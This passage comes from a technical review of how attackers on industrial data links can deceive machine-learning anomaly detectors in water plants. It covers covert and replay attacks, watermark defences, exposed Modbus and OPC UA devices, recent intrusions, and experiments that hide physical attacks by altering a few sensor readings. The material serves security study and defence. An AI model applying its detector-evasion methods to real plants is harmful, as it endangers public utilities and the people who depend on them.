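| Replay | Give some periods extra weight; pass off old operation as recent | Repeat easy periods, or slip in records from training, to raise the score | Show a healthy past while the plant changes |
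| Alter | Poison the model by shifting what counts as normal | Move the threshold; hide errors or create them | Evade the model |
| Insert | Poison the model with invented records | Do the same with invented cases | Add false readings that compete with the true ones |

These six powers overlap, because an attacker who can read, block and insert messages can also do the rest. They can delay a message by blocking it and sending it later, or alter it by blocking it and sending a changed copy. Insertion alone is weak against live inputs because the true reading still arrives. A controller that receives 700 mm and 950 mm in the same second may use whichever came last. *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* describes how an attacker can overcome this problem on a wireless link.

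In that 2018 paper, the attacker jams or overpowers the legitimate sensor's signal and substitutes a false one, without needing to read the true value.

Real attackers may hold only some of these powers. Rescorla and Korver distinguish machines on the path between sender and receiver, which can read, change or remove messages, from machines off the path, which can send forged messages but do not necessarily see the replies. An intruder on the water company's office network might be able to send forged readings to SCADA without seeing any genuine ones. This intruder could insert false readings but could not replay genuine ones or make a false level continue smoothly from the true one. "Insecure channel" covers both positions, so a threat model has to specify which one the attacker holds.

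### What the assumption does not give the attacker

Controlling the data links does not let an attacker read the model's parameters. The sensor and supervisory links carry readings, but an autoencoder's weights travel only over the model-delivery link, and only when someone installs or updates the model. An attacker who reads the training data can train a surrogate, which may behave much like the real model without being identical to it. Query access requires seeing the model's outputs as well as writing its inputs. If an alarm only lights a lamp in the control room, an attacker on the sensor link cannot tell whether a trial reading set it off.

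An attacker needs another kind of access to change the model's code. They might get it by taking over the link that delivers the model, but a threat model that covers only "training and test data" leaves that link out.

Assuming insecure channels does not imply endpoint compromise either, which is control of a device at the end of a link. The difference matters most once a plant protects its links. If LIT-101 signs every reading with a secret key, an attacker on the wire cannot forge a valid reading, but an attacker who controls the sensor can sign a false level of 700 mm. Dolev and Yao's saboteur is a legitimate user and also has a key, but can use it only under the saboteur's own name. The equivalent in the plant would be a contractor who has a valid login but cannot produce LIT-101's signature.

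An intruder may use a link to break into a device, for instance by sending a message that exploits a flaw in the PLC's software, but this requires the flaw as well as the link. Rescorla and Korver exclude compromised end-systems because protecting against them is "extraordinarily difficult", though they add that a good protocol can limit the damage. Arkko and Farrell (2021), in *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model*, proposed adding compromised and malicious endpoints to the Internet's threat model, arguing that it is often necessary to protect against them too.

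### Leaked keys and physical access

Between an attacker who knows no secrets and one who owns the whole device lie many partial leaks. Canetti and Krawczyk (2001), in *Analysis of Key-Exchange Protocols and Their Use for Building Secure Channels*, built a model around them. Their attacker has full control of the links and realistic limits on computing power. The attacker can also obtain secrets through three explicit attacks:

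- A session-state reveal exposes the working data of an unfinished session (one run of the protocol), such as a random number that goes into the key.
- A session-key query exposes the key of a completed session.
- A party corruption exposes everything in a device's memory, including its long-term keys, and gives the attacker control of the device from then on.

Separating these attacks lets a designer work out how far the damage from each leak spreads. Suppose the PLC and the historian agree on a new key every day, and an intruder finds Tuesday's key in a backup. The intruder can read Tuesday's traffic, but a protocol that is secure in this model keeps Wednesday's key safe. If the intruder takes the PLC's long-term key on Friday, they can pose as the PLC from then on. A protocol with forward secrecy still protects earlier sessions other than Tuesday's, provided that both devices have erased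 the session keys. The intruder then can't read the traffic they recorded from those sessions or use it to train a surrogate.

Moran addresses even smaller leaks. In the ordinary Dolev-Yao model, an attacker either knows a key or does not. But timing or power measurements can gradually narrow down a key, for example from $2^{128}$ candidates to about $2^{50}$. Moran represents how much the attacker knows about each secret as a number between 0 and 1 and updates it with every observation. A corrected version of the Needham-Schroeder protocol passed the usual check but could fail once enough leaks had accumulated. The outcome depends on how much each observation reveals, which the analyst has to specify.

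None of these models represents the water itself. Rocchetto and Tippenhauer's extension for physical presence, cyber-physical Dolev-Yao (CPDY), has rules for the plant as well as for the attacker's actions. For example, the water level rises when the inflow valve is open and the pump is off. With further rules for heating, the search also found an attack in which someone heats the water until the tank bursts. Each search took less than two seconds.

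The speed comes from leaving out the equations of the process. The rules give the direction of a change but not its rate, so they can't show how long an overflow would take or whether a detector would catch it in time. The search can also find only physical actions that someone has written down as rules. Even so, CPDY shows that the insecure-channel assumption leaves out some attacks. An intruder can heat the tank while every sensor sends accurate readings over a link that nobody has tampered with.

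### When the attacker controls every reading

At the other extreme, the attacker controls every reading and can simulate a healthy plant. No detector that only monitors the data can reliably catch this attacker, however good its model is.

To see why, let $A$ be the set of reading sequences that trigger an alarm. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of sequences from a healthy plant, and $Q$ the distribution of the sequences that the attacker sends. The probability of a false alarm is $P(A)$, and the probability of catching the attack is $Q(A)$. For any detector,

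$$Q(A) \le P(A) + d(P,Q),$$

where $d(P,Q)$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of sequences. A perfect simulation makes $d$ zero, so the detector catches the attack no more often than it raises a false alarm on a healthy plant. If the simulation is slightly off, with $d = 0.1$, a detector with a false-alarm probability of 0.5% catches the attack at most 10.5% of the time. A larger neural network or more training data can bring a detector closer to this bound but not beyond it.

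*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) similarly defines an undetectable attack as one that every monitor in a given class misses. It assumes the attackers have complete knowledge and unlimited computing power. *Networked Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems subject to malicious attacks* (2016) describes a detector that predicts a set of acceptable next readings and raises an alarm when a reading falls outside it. An attacker who knows the set and sees the true reading can always avoid the alarm by adding whatever amount brings the reading back inside.

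The easiest way for an attacker to simulate sensor readings is to replay a recording, as in the attack on all the sensors that *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) models. But if an operator changes the target level during the replay, the recorded level will not respond, and a detector that also receives the commands may detect the mismatch.

A covert attack, which *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) reviews, avoids this problem by changing both commands and readings. The attacker adds a signal $a_u$ to the commands, calculates its effect on the readings, $a_y = G a_u$, and subtracts that effect before the readings reach the detector. Here $G$ describes how the plant turns a change in commands into a change in readings. If $y_0$ stands for the readings that the plant would have produced without the attack, the detector receives

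$$\tilde{y} = y_0 + G a_u - a_y = y_0.$$

Suppose the attacker lets extra water into the tank, so that the level rises 10 mm a minute faster than it should, and subtracts the extra rise from LIT-101's reading. After half an hour, the tank is 300 mm fuller than the operators believe. The attacker must also correct the reading from the flow meter FIT-101, which would otherwise show the extra inflow. An attacker who misjudges the extra rise and subtracts only 9.8 mm a minute leaves an error of 6 mm after half an hour, which may or may not stand out from the sensor's noise. If the tank overflows, the true level stays at the brim, so an attacker who keeps subtracting more each minute makes the reported level fall for no visible reason.

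The argument for an unbeatable attacker thus depends on several premises, and a plant's defenders can try to make any of them false. The attacker must control every reading that the detector uses. A single flow meter outside the attacker's control may be enough to expose a false level reading, and so may an operator who looks into the tank. The attacker's simulation must respond correctly to commands, keep pace with the plant and continue from the last true readings without a visible jump. *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* assumes that the attacker knows the system fully, following Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a defence should not rely on keeping its design secret. This assumption is sensible for a worst-case test, but it is not evidence that real intruders know a plant so well.

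The remaining assumption is that the detector only monitors the system. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) contrasts such passive defences with active ones, which inject a signal. The controller adds small random changes, called a physical watermark, to its commands and checks that the readings respond to them. An earlier recording does not contain this response, and a simulation contains it only if the attacker knows the random changes.

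This defence therefore depends on keeping the watermark secret, and an insecure command link can expose it. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) considers an attacker who can falsify every measurement and add inputs to the plant, but it assumes that the attacker cannot read the true control inputs. An attacker who can read them could feed the watermark into the simulation and produce the expected response.

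An attacker can carry out a perfect covert attack without reading the watermark. The attack subtracts only the effect of the attacker's own commands from the readings, so the plant's response to the watermark's random changes still reaches the detector. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* describes a countermeasure, a multiplicative watermark, that transforms the readings before they cross the link and reverses the transformation on arrival. The reversal distorts what the attacker subtracted, so the subtraction no longer cancels the effect of the attack. An attacker who learns the transformation can adjust the subtraction so that it cancels the effect again.

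## How insecure are real channels, and who attacks them?

Many industrial protocols give the receiver no way to check who sent a message, so an attacker may need only a network connection to send a plant a false command. Simulating a whole plant convincingly is harder because it takes rare knowledge.

### Protocols built for closed networks

Modbus, one of the most common of these protocols, dates from 1979. As Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues explain in *Missed Opportunities* (2022), engineers designed industrial networks to be isolated from all others, so they specified the protocols without encryption, authentication or protection against altered messages. When office networks later needed plant data, vendors moved the same protocols onto Ethernet and the Internet Protocol.

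A Modbus client reads and writes numbered memory locations in a server, which is often a PLC. Suppose the water plant's PLC keeps the reading from LIT-101 in location 10 and the command for pump P-101 in location 20. SCADA reads location 10 and gets 700. To start the pump, it writes 1 to location 20. Nothing in either message proves who sent it. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) points out that an attacker can intercept and change messages between the two machines, predict a connection's sequence numbers and inject messages into it, or simply open a new session.

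An attacker can switch the pump by opening a new session, but SCADA reads the level over its own connection. To falsify the level that SCADA receives, the attacker has to get into that existing connection or change the value inside the PLC.

Most of the older protocols now have a version that runs over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web pages. TLS encrypts the connection, detects altered messages and lets each end check the other's certificate. The dates below come from Dahlmanns and colleagues.

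| Protocol | Typical use | First specified | Secured with TLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | Energy, manufacturing, buildings | 1979 | 2018 |
| DNP3 | Electricity and water utilities, mainly in North America | 1993 | 2014 |
| IEC 60870-5-104 | Electricity transmission and distribution | 2000 | 2014 |
| EtherNet/IP | Factory automation | 2001 | 2015 |
| OPC UA | Data exchange between different makers' equipment | 2006 | Security built in from the start |

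A secured version of a protocol helps only when the devices at both ends support it. If a new SCADA server has to communicate with a twenty-year-old PLC, it must use the old protocol. Siemens added encryption and authentication to its S7 protocol in 2014 through a firmware update, but the update does not work on the older S7-300 controllers. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026) attributes the limited use of secured Modbus to its late arrival and the long working lives of industrial equipment. Rodda and Mavroudis suspect that owners also put off updates because updates require downtime and might disrupt a working process. Many organisations rely instead on firewalls and separate networks around the plant, so the devices have no protection once an attacker gets through.

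Cars have a similar problem. The Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, which Bosch introduced in the 1980s, connects a vehicle's electronic control units. Every unit on a bus receives every message, and a message's identifier gives its type and priority but does not prove who sent it. An attacker who takes over one unit can therefore imitate another on the same bus, for example by sending false wheel speeds. A classic CAN message holds at most eight bytes of data, which leaves little room for an authentication code, so SecOC, an automotive specification for authenticating messages, allows shortened codes. The newer CAN FD format raises the limit to 64 bytes.

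### What scans of the internet find

An attacker can use an unauthenticated protocol only if they can reach a device that runs it. Researchers count the devices reachable from the internet by sending requests to public addresses on each protocol's usual port and recording which addresses respond.

*2026 State of the Internet* (2026), from Censys, a company that runs such scans, reports about 134,000 hosts offering industrial control services in early 2026, up roughly 4% from 129,000 in 2024. Over 40,000 of them are in the United States. About 70% of all these hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, since a cellular modem is often the easiest way to connect a pump house or a remote well. The address of such a device identifies the phone company, so a researcher who finds the device may be unable to warn the utility. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec,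 2026) reports that one carrier, Verizon, hosts 27.5% of the exposed operator screens that Censys found.

Other counts differ widely. Rodda and Mavroudis found 68,243 devices across 15 protocols using Shodan, another scanning service. Bitsight, a security-ratings company, detected about 170,000 a month in 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Bitsight* (2026). For Modbus alone, the SANS Internet Storm Center found 54,770 devices with Censys, 33,036 with Shodan and about 6,300 with Shadowserver. Flare's *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (2026) describes four counts of exposed Rockwell controllers, the largest two and a half times the smallest, and attributes the difference to unstated choices of method.

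Some of the exposed devices are honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to imitate industrial equipment and attract attackers. In *All that Glitters is not Gold*, Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) tried to separate the decoys from working equipment, starting from roughly 150,000 devices in 175 countries, SecurityWeek reports. The share they identified as honeypots rose from almost 15% in April 2024 to 25% in January 2025, according to SC Media's *Elevated cyberattack exposure of ICS instances found*. A scanner that recognises only well-known decoys will count the better ones as real equipment, so the true number of exposed devices is probably lower than the raw counts, though it is still at least in the tens of thousands.

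Few of these devices protect their connections. Between April and July 2021, Dahlmanns and colleagues scanned the whole IPv4 address space (about 3.7 billion addresses) for ten protocols that have TLS versions. They found 967,551 hosts, of which 6.5% supported TLS. The share was 0.4% among hosts using traditional industrial protocols, and none of the 30,083 Modbus hosts offered the secured version. Of the hosts with TLS, 42% had weaknesses such as outdated ciphers or missing access control.

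Judging by the reported shares, about nine in ten of the nearly one million hosts used modern protocols such as MQTT, which also connects household gadgets. The 0.4% figure is therefore a better guide to plants than the total. But that figure is five years old, and the secured version of Modbus had existed for only three years at the time.

OPC UA has had security features from the start, but they are badly configured on most of the servers that scans can find. An OPC UA server offers its clients one or more security modes, which are "None", "Sign", which authenticates each message, and "SignAndEncrypt", which also encrypts it. In *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (2020), Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues scanned for these servers every week from February to August 2020. In the last scan they examined 1,114 servers and judged 92% of them badly configured. On 270 servers, "None" was the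 only mode. Another 280 supported nothing better than cryptographic methods withdrawn in 2017. The other 564 offered a method that was still sound, but only 16 of them refused weaker ones. Several hundred devices shared a single certificate, so an intruder who extracted the private key from one could impersonate the others.

A newer survey gives little reason to think this has improved. Bitsight's *OPC UA Exposure Snapshot* recorded 14,220 exposed devices in 99 countries from June 2024 to June 2025. According to FlowFuse's *OPC UA Protocol Security* (2026), 51.74% of these let clients in without credentials, and among those that reported their security modes, 80.26% supported "None". The total is not comparable with the earlier survey's, because it covers a whole year rather than a single scan. Supporting "None" is less serious than offering only "None". It may let a stranger connect without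 protection, but it does not by itself let the stranger alter messages between a SCADA server and a PLC that already sign them.

Scans from outside cannot measure the link between LIT-101 and its PLC, or any other link inside a closed plant. Operators who leave a controller on the public internet may be more careless than most, in which case the scans overstate how insecure other plants are. But operators who trust their firewall have less reason to encrypt the traffic behind it. The scans do show that cryptographic protection was rare among systems exposed to the public internet, which needed it most.

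### Documented intrusions

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is the best-known attack on a plant. It damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment site. It got into the PLCs through the engineers' programming software, recorded data from normal operation and replayed them during the sabotage, so the monitoring systems showed the process running normally. Encrypting the supervisory link would not have exposed this replay attack, because the false data came from a compromised endpoint, the PLC itself.

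Other attackers have read or sent messages in the industrial protocols themselves. Rodda and Mavroudis mention VPNFilter, which captured Modbus traffic in 2018 and sent it to its operators. An attacker needs this kind of read access to collect data for a surrogate model, although nothing suggests that anyone used VPNFilter that way. In 2024, malware called FrostyGoop injected Modbus commands that cut off heating in Ukrainian apartment buildings. Modbus did not authenticate commands, so FrostyGoop's operators could send well-formed ones to any controller they reached. Industroyer in 2016 and Industroyer2 in 2022 misused IEC 60870-5-104 in attacks aimed at energy distribution.

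The recent attacks on American water systems needed even less. In November 2023, CyberAv3ngers, a group US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, began compromising Unitronics PLCs. *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023) describes devices that were open to the internet and still had their default passwords. The attackers took over at least 75 of them and replaced their control programs.

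A later, more capable campaign has disrupted PLCs in the water, energy and government sectors since at least March 2026, according to the FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The attackers rented servers, installed the manufacturers' programming software and used it to connect to badly configured controllers. They copied the project files, which contain a controller's program, then changed or deleted parts of the logic. They also manipulated the data on operators' screens. Some changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so a system could enter an unsafe state without alerting anyone. At one site, the attackers left the ordinary program running and added instructions that overrode the ones keeping the process within safe limits.

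ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) reports that Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the preparations back 18 months. On one day in November 2025, the attackers sent 4,423 probes to 16 organisations, spread out at random to stay below the thresholds of scan detectors. Siemens, which worked with Unit 42, found no previously unknown flaws in its products. Because the attackers used real engineering software, their traffic looked much like an engineer's normal session. An anomaly detector trained on network traffic would have had little except the source address and the time of day to tell the two apart.

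The attacks of July 2026 were cruder. Beginning on 27 July, water utilities in at least seven states reported incidents to the FBI, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers reached Rockwell MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 controllers over the internet, then changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords. Operators could no longer see or control the equipment. Some sites lost water pressure and some flooded. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) also reports boil-water notices, long periods of manual operation, and attacks on utilities with mature security programmes.

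CISA later counted more than 100 exposed water systems that attackers had targeted that month, most often through a PLC connected directly to a cellular modem, as SecureWorld reported in *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The number of successful break-ins may be smaller. The attackers' identity is also uncertain. The FBI and EPA named nobody, while TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* mentions reports of an Iranian group.

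These two campaigns would have affected a machine-learning model differently. In July, a changed network address cut the PLC off from SCADA, so a detector in the control room would have received no live inputs. In the earlier campaign, if the attackers altered the value inside the PLC, the historian and the detector would also have received the false level. If they altered only the operator's screen, the detector would still have had the true level and might have raised an alarm. It is unclear from the FBI and CISA's account which of these happened at each site.

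### Has anyone attacked a plant's model?

None of the accounts above describes an attack on a machine-learning model. The intruders targeted controllers, passwords, programs and screens. This is only weak evidence that attacks on models have never happened, because a poisoned model may leave few traces and an investigator who finds a rewritten PLC has little reason to examine the training data. The accounts do suggest that intruders who can switch a pump directly don't need to fool a model first.

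Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers also use simple means to get past machine-learning systems outside industrial plants. Phishers, for instance, can blur or crop a copied company logo to evade a detector that looks for such logos. Many attacks in research papers instead depend on the gradient, which shows how to adjust each input to change a model's output fastest. Apruzzese and colleagues also observe that security practitioners have not prioritised defences against these sophisticated attacks.

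For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners how they use AI. They concluded that every attack type they considered could apply to some real system, but that researchers often overestimate what the attacker knows or can obtain. The survey was not specifically about industrial plants, where an attacker is more likely to have write access to an old protocol than the full knowledge of the model that researchers often assume.

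CISA still warns, in its 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, that attackers can manipulate data, models and deployment software to produce wrong results or bypass safety measures. It also notes that gathering a plant's operational data in one place, as training requires, gives an intruder material for planning a more precise attack on the process. A utility that sends its historian's records to a vendor's cloud takes on that risk even if the detector never fails.

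### AI and the attacker's skill

AI already helps people find industrial equipment. Shodan takes screenshots of exposed services and runs an image classifier over them, so users can search for pictures of operator screens. Its text recognition can also find screens that contain words such as "PLC" or "Flow". Rodda and Mavroudis point out that sorting these images once took manual work or produced many false matches, which gave the equipment some protection through obscurity.

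Automated scanning for industrial equipment may be growing too. *Characterizing AI-Assisted Bot Traffic in Darknet Data* (2026) analysed 192 million packets sent to unused internet addresses, where no legitimate traffic should arrive. The share aimed at 17 industrial ports rose from 0.82% in 2021 to 1.51% in 2025, whereas ports chosen at random would give about 0.026%. But the most common industrial protocol in the 2025 data was EtherNet/IP on an alternative port. If that is port 2222, some of the traffic may have come from bots looking for ordinary remote-login servers, which often use the same port. The rise also does not show that AI was behind the scans.

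AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws would have added little to the campaigns of 2026, because the controllers accepted connections from anyone or nearly anyone. They matter more to a plant that has followed the FBI's advice and put its PLCs behind a secure gateway. An intruder there needs stolen credentials or a flaw in the gateway, a workstation or the historian. Threat models have often treated finding and exploiting such a flaw as work for a well-funded specialist. If an AI system can do much of that work, a criminal or hacktivist with modest skills may be able to do it too, and it becomes reasonable to assume that more kinds of attacker can compromise an endpoint.

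Old equipment makes attacks easier. Rodda and Mavroudis found about 1,200 exposed MicroLogix 1400 controllers with a flaw that could let an attacker run code on them, more than seven years after its disclosure. Because the flaw is already public, an attacker only has to turn its description into a working attack, which AI can speed up. In other cases, general hacking skill may be enough. Pogorelec reports that more than 80% of the exposed industrial hosts in the Censys data also run an ordinary service, such as a web server or remote login, which an attacker can enter through without understanding any industrial protocol.

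Knowledge of the plant is harder to get, though easier than it used to be. Manufacturers publish manuals that list what each memory location does, and a stolen project file contains the logic that connects the sensors to the pumps. An AI system could help an outsider read both. But neither contains the tank's fill rate on a given day or the detector's alarm threshold, so the attacker would still have to learn these from the plant's data or guess.

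## What can an attacker on the channel do to a model in operation?

An intruder who doesn't know the tank's fill rate or the detector's alarm threshold can start by eavesdropping on the channel. Each reading sent over an unprotected link reveals more about how the plant normally behaves, and an anomaly detector learns from the same kind of data.

### What an attacker learns by listening

An attacker who taps the supervisory link can collect much the same data as the historian stores and use them to train a surrogate detector, such as an autoencoder. Because the surrogate and the plant's detector approximate the same physical process, false readings that the surrogate reconstructs accurately will often produce a low error in the plant's detector too.

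Another way to build a surrogate is to send the target model many inputs and train on its answers, which Wang and colleagues call model extraction. Trial-and-error attacks risk setting off the alarm and can need a great many inputs, whereas an attacker who works from recordings sends none. In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) counted the queries for one trial-and-error attack on a network intrusion detector, which classifies traffic instead of sensor readings. The attack used 10 queries for one kind of malicious traffic, 29,120 for another and 328,870 for a third.

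Recordings don't contain the alarm threshold, but the attacker can compensate by choosing false readings with a very low error in the surrogate. The attacker has no similar way to compensate for conditions missing from the recordings. For example, a month of recordings from dry weather won't show how the plant runs after a storm.

### How much listening does it take to hijack a control loop?

*Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues, 2018) analyses an attacker who can read and replace both the sensor readings and the commands. The attacker first only observes, estimating how the plant responds to commands. They then send the plant harmful commands while feeding the controller readings from a simulation. If the controller detects the attack, it shuts the plant down.

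In the simplest case, a single number $X_k$ describes the plant at step $k$. For the water tank, this could be the distance of the level from its target. It changes according to

$$X_{k+1} = aX_k + U_k + W_k,$$

where $U_k$ is the command, $W_k$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and $a$ determines how much of the present deviation carries over to the next step. The controller knows $a$ exactly. The attacker knows the form of the equation but has to estimate $a$ from the states and commands on the links, for example by least squares. With an estimate $\hat{a}$, the attacker then generates false readings

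$$V_{k+1} = \hat{a}V_k + U_k + \tilde{W}_k,$$

where $\tilde{W}_k$ is artificial noise with the same variance as the real noise. Unlike a recording, these readings respond to the controller's commands, including any watermark in them.

The detector subtracts the value it expects from each new reading. In normal operation, only the noise $W_k$ remains. During the attack, the remainder is

$$V_{k+1} - aV_k - U_k = \tilde{W}_k + (\hat{a} - a)V_k.$$

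The attacker's estimation error thus leaks into the remainder and increases its variance. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when this variance differs from $\sigma^2$ by more than a tolerance $\delta$, and let $P$ be the mean square of the false readings. In the long run, the attacker escapes detection if

$$|\hat{a} - a| < \sqrt{\delta / P}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and $P = 4$, the attacker must estimate $a$ to within about 0.16 to stay hidden. If $a$ is 1, an estimate of 0.9 is close enough, but 0.8 is not.

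Longer listening improves the estimate. An attacker who uses least squares on $L$ observations escapes detection in the long run with a probability of at least

$$1 - \frac{2}{(1 + \delta/P)^{L/2}}.$$

For $\delta = 0.1$ and $P \approx 0.91$, as in one of the paper's examples, this guarantees about a 30% chance after 20 observations, 75% after 40 and 99% after 100. The paper also derives an upper limit that holds for every learning method and is lower when the traffic reveals less about $a$ or the attacker starts with a wider range of possible values.

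In simulations, an attacker who watched for 8 steps and then simulated the plant succeeded more often than one who replayed a 20-step recording.

The controller can make it harder for an attacker to learn the plant's dynamics by adding a signal to its commands. When Khojasteh and colleagues added random noise with a variance of 9 to a simulated plant whose own noise had a variance of 1, the attacker succeeded less often for the same listening time. A variance of 16 reduced the success rate further. But they warn that strong noise can speed up some learning methods, because a plant's dynamics are easier to learn when it moves more. They therefore derived a condition under which an added signal is certain to lower their upper limit on the attacker's chance of success. One signal that meets this condition damps the plant's movements, which leaves the attacker less to learn from but makes control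 less efficient.

This analysis assumes unusual advantages for both sides. The attacker sees every state exactly and controls both links, and the controller knows $a$ perfectly. A detector that learned the plant's behaviour from data would have some estimation error, and its tolerance would have to be wide enough to cover that error, giving the attacker more room to act undetected.

### Hiding a physical attack from a neural network

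Erba and colleagues tested neural-network detectors against attackers who can change only some of the readings. In their scenario, a physical attack is already under way, such as shutting off a pump, and the true readings would trigger an alarm. The attacker uses access to the supervisory link to alter readings on their way to SCADA, which feeds the detector. The PLCs still receive the true readings because the sensor link is untouched.

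The attacker's access varied:

- An *unconstrained* attacker can read and change every reading, for instance after taking over SCADA.
- A *partially constrained* attacker can read everything but change only some readings. A wiretap on the network together with one hijacked substation would give this access.
- A *fully constrained* attacker can read and change only the same limited set, such as the readings from one hijacked substation.

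The data come from two water-distribution systems. BATADAL, from a competition for attack detectors, is a simulation with a year of normal operation, 14 attacks and 43 variables sampled every 15 minutes. WADI is a physical testbed at the same university as SWaT. Its data cover 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks, with readings from 82 sensors every second.

The main detector was an autoencoder with its threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the training errors. To reduce false alarms, it averaged the error over 45 minutes in BATADAL and one minute in WADI. Without any concealment, its recall, the share of time steps under attack that it flagged, was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI. Because recall is measured over time steps rather than attacks, even a recall of 0.12 could mean at least one alarm during every attack, which may be all an operator needs.

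They compared three ways of hiding the attack. The replay used readings from the same time of day a few days earlier.

The white-box iterative attack finds the sensor reading that the network reproduces least accurately, tries other values from that sensor's normal range and keeps the one that lowers the error most. It repeats this until the total error falls below the threshold or the attacker runs out of attempts. Wang and colleagues exclude white-box attacks from their survey of evasion as less realistic in working systems, so this attack's results are best read as a worst case.

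The autoencoder attack needs only recordings of normal traffic. The attacker trains an autoencoder on them, passes the plant's abnormal readings through it and sends the output to SCADA. The output resembles normal operation, so the plant's detector reconstructs it accurately. The attacker has to correct some values before sending them. For example, a pump's status must be exactly 0 or 1, and its speed must be zero if it is off.

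The table gives the detector's recall after each attack. A lower number means better concealment.

| Attacker's access | Attack | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | None | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Reads and changes everything | Replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| Reads and changes everything | Iterative | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Reads and changes everything | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Reads everything, changes one PLC's readings | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
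| Reads everything, changes one PLC's readings | Iterative | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Reads everything, changes one PLC's readings | Autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Reads and changes one PLC's readings | Autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.45 |

An attacker who controls every reading has little reason to do anything more sophisticated than replay a recording of the whole plant, because the recorded readings come from real operation and are therefore consistent with one another.

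### Why a partial replay raises more alarms

Suppose a tank is filling this morning with its pump off. Three days ago, the pump was running and the level was falling. If an attacker replays the level readings from then but can't change the pump's status, the detector receives a falling level with the pump off. Each reading is normal by itself, but the combination never occurred in training. Erba and colleagues call this a contextual anomaly.

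In BATADAL, replaying all 43 variables cut the detector's recall from 0.60 to zero. Replaying only 35 raised recall to 0.69, and replaying only 25 raised it to 0.94, so in both cases the attack was easier to detect than with no concealment.

A rough count shows why the middle of the range is worst. If $k$ of the 43 readings are old and the rest are current, $k(43-k)$ pairs mix the two: 120 for $k = 40$, 280 for $k = 35$ and 450 for $k = 25$. Many of these pairs are not physically connected, but each one that is could produce a contradiction.

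The paper concludes that a replay backfires if the attacker controls less than 95% of the readings. That fits BATADAL better than WADI, where replaying 70 of the 82 readings (85%) still lowered recall from 0.68 to 0.55. Replaying ten or fewer also lowered it, and replaying four brought it down to 0.44. Even in BATADAL, replaying the readings of a single PLC lowered recall to 0.36, so which readings the attacker controls can matter as much as how many. One possible reason is that the readings from one PLC are closely related, so an old set of them stays consistent.

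### Why four sensors were enough

The iterative attack cut recall on WADI from 0.68 to 0.12 by altering the readings of only four of the 82 sensors. Altering fifteen readings reduced recall to 0.07, the same as altering all 82.

Changing the readings of so few sensors can be enough to hide an attack because the detector squares the errors, so the largest ones make up most of its score. In an invented example, a physical attack leaves four sensors with an error of 0.5 and the other 78 with an error of 0.01. The score, which is the mean of the squared errors, is 0.0123, and the four sensors account for more than 99% of it. If the attacker reduces their errors to 0.1, the score drops to 0.0006, although the other 78 readings are unchanged.

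The attacker in this experiment knew the detector completely and could choose the four most useful sensors, which Erba and colleagues identified as the ones that the unconstrained attack had changed most often. Knowledge of the detector made a clear difference, since the autoencoder attack, which lacks it, lowered recall only to 0.27 with four sensors chosen for that attack. The effect of choosing the sensors is harder to judge. An iterative attacker limited to one PLC's sensors also brought recall down to 0.12, but a PLC in WADI probably has many more than four sensors.

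The detector was harder to fool on BATADAL, where changing four readings reduced recall to 0.35 with the iterative attack and 0.49 with the autoencoder. However, Ennaji and colleagues summarise a separate experiment on SWaT, in which Zizzo and colleagues found that changing an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors could hide attacks from a different type of neural network. That attacker also had detailed access to the model.

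The autoencoder attack is somewhat less effective when the attacker can't read the rest of the plant. When the attacker could read and change only one PLC's data, the detector's recall was 0.39 in BATADAL and 0.45 in WADI, compared with 0.34 and 0.36 when they could read everything. The paper treats the other two attacks as unaffected by this restriction. That is right for the replay attack but doubtful for the iterative attack, because computing the detector's error requires all the readings.

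The autoencoder attack also needs little data. It cut recall to 0.14 with all the normal data from BATADAL, and to 0.22 with a random 5% of it. For WADI, where 5% is about 16 hours of data, the paper reports a recall of 0.24 in the main text and 0.50 in an appendix, both below the original 0.68. A random sample covers more varied conditions than 16 consecutive hours, so an attacker who listened for less than a day might do worse.

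The attacker also does not need to know which kind of network the plant uses. With control of every reading, the same autoencoder attack on BATADAL cut the recall of a recurrent network from 0.63 to 0.12 and that of a convolutional network from 0.67 to 0.18. With control of only four readings, it cut recall to 0.38 and 0.50 respectively.

### Can the attacker keep up with the plant?

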